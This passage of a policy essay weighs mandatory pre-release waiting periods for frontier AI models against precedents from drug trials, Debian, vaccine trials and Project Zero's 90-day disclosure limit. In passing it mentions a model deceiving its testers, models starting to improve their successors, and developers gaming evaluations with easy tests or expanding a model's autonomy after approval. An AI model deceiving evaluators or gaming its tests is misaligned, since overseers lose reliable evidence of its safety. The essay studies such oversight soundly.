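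A hold also reverses the default. Before a hold, the trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond. Afterwards, the company has to answer the agency's objections and can't start the trial until the agency lifts the hold, even if the FDA misses its 30-day deadline for replying to a complete answer. This seems better for AI than either default on its own, because a reviewer couldn't block a harmless model simply by doing nothing, and a developer couldn't release a model with a known fault by waiting for a deadline to pass.

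Two other safeguards reduce the risk of the initial default. An ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts, even if the FDA stays silent. A first trial also usually exposes only a small number of closely monitored people, and general sale requires a separate FDA approval. The nearest equivalent to a first trial in AI would be a limited release to a few partners. Automatically releasing a model to the whole public after 30 days would copy the FDA's waiting period without these safeguards.

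Companies can reduce the effect of the 30-day wait. A company that expects a hold can withdraw its application to avoid a formal order. It can also start with a modest study and add others later. Once the application is in effect, a new study under it can begin without another wait, as soon as the company has sent the plan to the FDA and an ethics committee has approved it. The FDA can still halt a study at any time, but it has to notice the problem while the study is running or about to start.

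The first trial can also take place abroad. Australia, for example, lets many early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the national regulator, which does not evaluate the data beforehand. The FDA may later accept the results if the trial met its standards. Starting abroad is legitimate and may give patients useful drugs sooner, but the American waiting period then applies only to companies that choose to start in the United States.

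The gap for added studies is the most relevant to AI. A developer could file for a cautious version of a model, wait 30 days and then add tools, longer memory or more autonomy under the same filing. The European code's exception for similar models would catch some of these changes, because it requires the company to compare tools and safeguards as well as scores. A statute could go further and require a new wait for any change that materially increases the model's power to act.

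### Debian: passing tests buys time

In the drug and merger systems, a reviewer decides whether to shorten the wait. Debian, a free operating system, leaves most such decisions to a program. Volunteers first upload a new version of a package to an edition called "unstable", where other people can install it. The package waits there while the program regularly checks whether it can move to the "testing" edition.

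According to Debian's reference manual for developers, a package normally has to spend 10, 5 or 2 days in the unstable edition before it can move to testing, depending on whether its maintainer marked it as low, medium or high urgency. It must also work with the other packages in testing and introduce no new release-critical bugs, which are faults serious enough to keep it out of a stable release. Many packages come with automated tests. If these pass, the program that manages migration shortens the wait by three days, but never to less than two, so a medium-urgency package can move after two days instead of five. The program normally blocks a new version that fails a test the version in testing passes.

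Under these rules, a 30-day wait would still be running when assessors found model C's fault on day 12. Their report of a release-critical fault would block the model until the developer uploaded a repaired version on day 42, which would restart the wait. Passing tests would shorten the new wait by three days, so the model could move on day 69. Nobody has to approve the move in the usual sense, because the people who wrote the pass conditions made that judgement in advance. The rule still depends on results, since a failed test or a serious bug report blocks the move.

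An AI rule could copy the discount by cutting a 30-day wait to 14 days for models with strong evidence of safety. The developer could then release Model A on day 14. Unlike a completion rule, this would reward the developer for good evidence, not just for finishing quickly. But it would also give the developer a reason to choose easy tests and argue that they were strong.

Debian's maintainers have similar opportunities. They choose the urgency of their own uploads, and the highest urgency since the last migration carries over, so an ordinary update that follows an urgent repair can get the same two-day wait. They also write many of the tests and decide which of their own to label "superficial", meaning that they check little more than whether a program starts. Passing only superficial tests does not shorten the wait. This works fairly well among volunteers, who gain little when a package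 reaches the testing distribution three days early. An AI developer that loses sales every day it waits would have a much stronger reason to leave the label off.

Tests and a minimum age can also both miss a serious problem. In early 2024 an attacker who had spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, hid a backdoor in a new version. Debian's security advisory of 29 March lists the testing edition among those affected, so a compromised version had already completed its waiting period in the unstable edition. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual.

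Debian's automated tests mostly check whether software works, and the backdoored version of xz did work. Evidence should therefore shorten a wait only if it concerns the danger that the wait is meant to reveal. For example, passing every test of biological knowledge should not reduce the time testers have to find out whether a model deceives them.

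## Are fixed durations arbitrary?

All of these combined rules contain a number of days, and critics object that any such number is arbitrary. The Blaze (2026), for example, described the US reviews of frontier models as "arbitrary pauses". The article is loose about the rule, since it has the government enforcing a 30-day review that Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) correctly described as voluntary. But the objection itself is a serious one. Put more carefully, it goes like this:

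- Some models are more dangerous than others.
- The time it takes to learn how dangerous a model is also varies.
- Any single number of days is therefore too long for some models and too short for others.
- No evidence favours one number over another.
- So a rule should name the work that developers have to finish, and not a number of days.

### Do different models need different waits?

A more dangerous model doesn't always need a longer wait before release. If testers find on day 2 that a model can break into well-protected networks, the developer needs better safeguards, and more weeks of the same tests would add little. A harmless model may take longer to assess, because testers have to rule out many dangers before they can clear it.

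The time an assessment needs probably varies too, but the best-known figures measure how long the developer allowed, which may be very different. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing the Financial Times, reported in April 2025 that GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while testers had only days for the newer o3. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with its competitors, and OpenAI pointed to more efficient automated tests. Some parts of an assessment, though, such as the laboratory work in a biology trial, take the same time for every model.

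If the times do differ, any single number will be wrong for most models, but one number can still be better than the others. Suppose each day of unnecessary waiting does an amount of harm a, and each day by which the wait falls short of what a model needed does an amount b. Making the wait one day longer adds a for every model that was ready and prevents b for every model that wasn't. Lengthening it is worthwhile until the wait is long enough for a share b/(a + b) of all models.

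In an invented example, ten models need 10, 12, 14, 18, 20, 25, 28, 30, 45 and 60 days. If a wait that is a day too short is three times as bad as one that is a day too long, the wait should cover at least 75 per cent of the models, which makes it 30 days. If it is six times as bad, the share is 86 per cent and the wait is 45 days. Real figures would be hard to estimate, but a regulator that had estimated them would have a reason for its number. It would have little reason to prefer 30 days to 31, but that difference hardly matters. The objection that fixed durations are arbitrary is serious only if nobody can explain why the wait should be 30 days rather than 3 or 300.

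### Where the current numbers come from

It is largely fair to say that no evidence supports the specific durations in current proposals. Anthropic's 14-day trial is an example. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one. That is a reason for some delay, but it would support 7 or 21 days equally well.

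Amodei suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for the whole industry, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He wants a principled way to draw a line between routine uses of AI in research and models that build their successors alone. In the passage, he explains why he wants a line but not why it should be at 60 or 90 days.

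An older forum post, *Proposal*, suggests that laboratories promise to pause for perhaps four months if an AI argues for its own improvement. Its author thought an indefinite pause, until the laboratory had better tools for checking the model, would be more robust but too costly for laboratories to accept. The four-month figure is therefore based on what laboratories might agree to.

The US government's 30 days came out of bargaining over a longer period proposed in a draft. Outsiders can't check whether the framework that agencies later wrote contains a better reason, because the administration still hadn't released the text in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

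| Length | Where it appears | Reason for the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | annawang's wait before internal use | Problems in more capable models may take longer to appear, which explains the rise |
| 14 days | Anthropic's trial | Even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once |
| 20 business days | EU code and the evaluators' standard AEF-1 | Evaluators often need this long for the stages of an evaluation |
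| 30 days | US executive order | None published; reached by bargaining |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposed speed limit | None in the passage that sets it; an agency could increase it |
| 90 days | Draft of the US order | None published |
| About four months | *Proposal* | Laboratories would find an indefinite delay too costly |
| Nine months | AI Futures Project's lag for AI research | None in the sentence that annawang quotes |

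Only the 20-business-day period is based on how long the work takes, and the sentences miclchen quotes from the two documents include no calculation for it. The number probably reflects evaluators' experience, but readers can't check how many of the days are for designing a test or analysing its results.

A fixed duration may be about right even if it was chosen for poor reasons. One way to check is to compare it with what the wait is supposed to achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) does this for Amodei's speed limit, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up AI research. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind.

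Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year, or 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, because the gain per day was higher (2.6) for the 14-day wait. These estimates depend on a forecast of self-improvement that nobody can check yet, but they do give a reason to prefer one duration to another.

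Häggström makes a simpler estimate for the 14-day wait. He assumes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and no progress at all during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers these assumptions generous, and Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days suggests he is right. He thinks Anthropic should stop altogether.

Disagreements like this one are mostly about the purpose of waiting. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies that this would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the US lead over China, Lifland thinks it would probably also require an international agreement. Better evidence about how long testing takes won't narrow the disagreement between someone who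 wants a month to catch faults in one model and someone who wants years to solve alignment.

### How to derive a duration

A regulator that has decided what a fixed duration is for can calculate it from how long harm takes to appear, how long repairs take, or how much testing the regulator wants.

In October 2020, the FDA based a fixed duration on when vaccine harms usually appear. Before authorising a COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use, it wanted trial data with a median follow-up of at least two months after the final dose. Two of its vaccine officials, Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that harms plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks of vaccination. Two months covers that period and leaves two to three weeks to notice and study any harms that have appeared.

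Pfizer announced on 9 November 2020 that its COVID-19 vaccine worked, but it did not apply for authorisation until 20 November, when it had the two months of follow-up data the FDA had requested. President Trump had complained that the FDA was making it harder to approve a vaccine before the election that month. The agency kept the two-month period, for which it could give a medical reason.

Two months of follow-up could reveal late harms but not very rare ones. In June 2021 the FDA added a warning about heart inflammation to the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Symptoms usually began within days of a dose, so the trials had lasted long enough for cases to appear. But doctors reported only about 41 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29. The trials had too few young men to reveal a risk that small, and watching the same people for another month wouldn't have helped.

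For AI, the equivalent would be a record of how long after first use each serious fault was discovered, and developers' incident logs would be the obvious place to start. This record would probably be a weaker guide than the one the FDA had, because the human immune system responds to each new vaccine on a fairly similar schedule, while AI models change a lot between generations.

The 90-day limit used in software security began as a compromise and was then checked against data on repairs. When a researcher privately reports a flaw to a software maker, the maker usually gets a fixed time to repair it before the researcher publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known limit after it started in 2014. In 2015 the team described 90 days as a middle course between the limits of 45 and 120 days that others used. It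 also reported that makers had met the 90-day limit for 85 per cent of the 154 bugs they had fixed by then.

Project Zero has since adjusted the rule for cases where a single deadline worked badly. In 2015 it began giving software makers up to 14 extra days if their fix was nearly ready. In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install it. Makers get only seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

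The 90 days are a maximum for the software maker, so they work more like a review window than a waiting period. But the repair times behind them can help set the length of either. In 2021 makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier. If a wait is meant to let software makers repair flaws before attackers get a new model, 30 days would have been too short for an average repair in 2021. Averages for 2019 to 2021 ranged from 25 days for Linux to 109 for Oracle. AI tools may have shortened these times since, so a regulator would need current figures.

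A duration can also come from the amount of testing needed. As shown earlier, 3,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries. If the testers can complete 200 long runs a day, they need 15 days. With five times as many computers, they need three. But adding computers doesn't shorten a single run. If N runs each last L days and k can run at once, the whole test takes L × N/k days, and never less than L. When each run is a task that lasts a month, 3,000 runs take 450 days if 200 can run at once, and 30 days if all of them can. This is a good reason to lengthen the wait as models take on longer tasks.

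Some of these times have to be added together, because nobody can repair a fault before finding it. A regulator that wanted to allow for the 15 days of runs followed by a repair like model C's, which took 30 days including the retest, would need 45 days.

### Is "finished" any less arbitrary?

Even if a number of days is partly arbitrary, that isn't a reason for a rule to name the work instead, because somebody also has to decide how much work is enough. The 3,000 runs depend on a 95 per cent standard, which is a convention. A 90 per cent standard would need about 2,300 runs and a 99 per cent standard about 4,600, so at 200 runs a day, testing would finish on day 12 under the first and day 23 under the second. If the regulator cared about failures that occur once in 10,000 tries, it would need about 30,000 runs, or 150 days.

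A rule can avoid fixed durations by using a qualitative standard. In its safety reviews, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. This standard can adapt to any model, but OpenAI decides what counts as "sufficient" in each case.

The objection has some merit, because we can learn more about a model's failure rate from a number of runs than from a number of days. From 3,000 clean runs, we can calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails, whereas we can't infer anything about the failure rate from knowing that thirty days have passed unless we also know what the testers did.

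A date is easy to check and hard to dispute. On day 25 of a 30-day wait, a developer can argue that its last two tests are unnecessary, but it can't deny that five days remain. Waits before internal use are harder to check, which was Tech Trenches' complaint about Anthropic's own delays. But everyone can see a public release, so outsiders can check the wait before it as long as the developer has filed the start date with someone else.

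Developers can still argue about the number before a legislature adopts it, as they did over the draft US order. Officials can defend the number more easily if they have a stated reason for it, such as a test that takes a month, because shortening the period would then mean giving up the test. If the 30 days came from bargaining, officials can only say that someone agreed to them, and the next round of bargaining may produce 14.

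### What a combined rule leaves to choose

If a rule requires both a finished assessment and a minimum wait, a minimum that is too short for a difficult model matters less, because an unfinished assessment or a reviewer's extension still delays release. The minimum can still be too long, as it is for Model A, which gets a clean result on day 12 but must wait until day 30. Shortening the wait for good results would again reward developers for choosing easy tests.

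Someone must still choose the floor, but the choice matters less. In the example with ten models, the best wait was 30 days when a missing day was three times as bad as a wasted one. Suppose extensions handle most of the difficult cases, so that a missing day is only half as bad as a wasted one. The floor then needs to cover only a third of the models, and the best floor falls to 18 days.

A completion requirement also makes it easier for the regulator to set a minimum wait. The minimum only has to allow time to find what the assessment is likely to miss, such as faults that appear in ordinary use or that outside critics notice, rather than time for the whole assessment. But if assessors often declare themselves finished too early, difficult cases won't get the extensions they need, and the regulator will have to lengthen the minimum again.

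### Revising the number

A rough initial duration is easier to defend if people expect to correct it. In *Developing AI Risk Management*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades to reach, and that companies should meanwhile adopt early, under-justified commitments and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This is reasonable for a company policy, but a statute is harder to change, so a legislature that wanted the same flexibility would have to let an agency set the duration within limits.

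Amodei would allow an agency to increase his 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic may lengthen its 14 days. A good schedule would also specify what evidence should lengthen or shorten the wait. For a 30-day wait, the agency could record the day anyone first noticed each serious fault. If several faults appeared on day 40 or 50, the wait was too short. The agency would have to keep recording after release, or every fault would seem to have appeared within the 30 days because nobody counted later ones.

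Evidence for a shorter wait takes much longer to collect. If ten models in a row have no serious fault that first appears after day 20, the share of models with such late faults could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the same 95 per cent standard as before. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, the agency would need 59 models without a late fault. At ten models a year that takes about six years, and by then the early models would be poor evidence about the new ones. An agency that followed the evidence strictly would therefore be quicker to lengthen its wait than to shorten it.

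Fixed durations also tend to go unchanged once they are set. When Project Zero changed its rules in 2021, it expected to cut its limit from 90 days to 84 the following year, partly because a multiple of seven makes weekend deadlines less likely. In July 2025 the limit was still 90 days, although the team had its own data on repair times and could change the limit without legislation. A statute could make the duration expire every two years unless the agency publishes its reasons for keeping or changing it. Any new duration should apply only to waits that start afterwards, so that a developer gains nothing by lobbying over a model whose wait has already begun.
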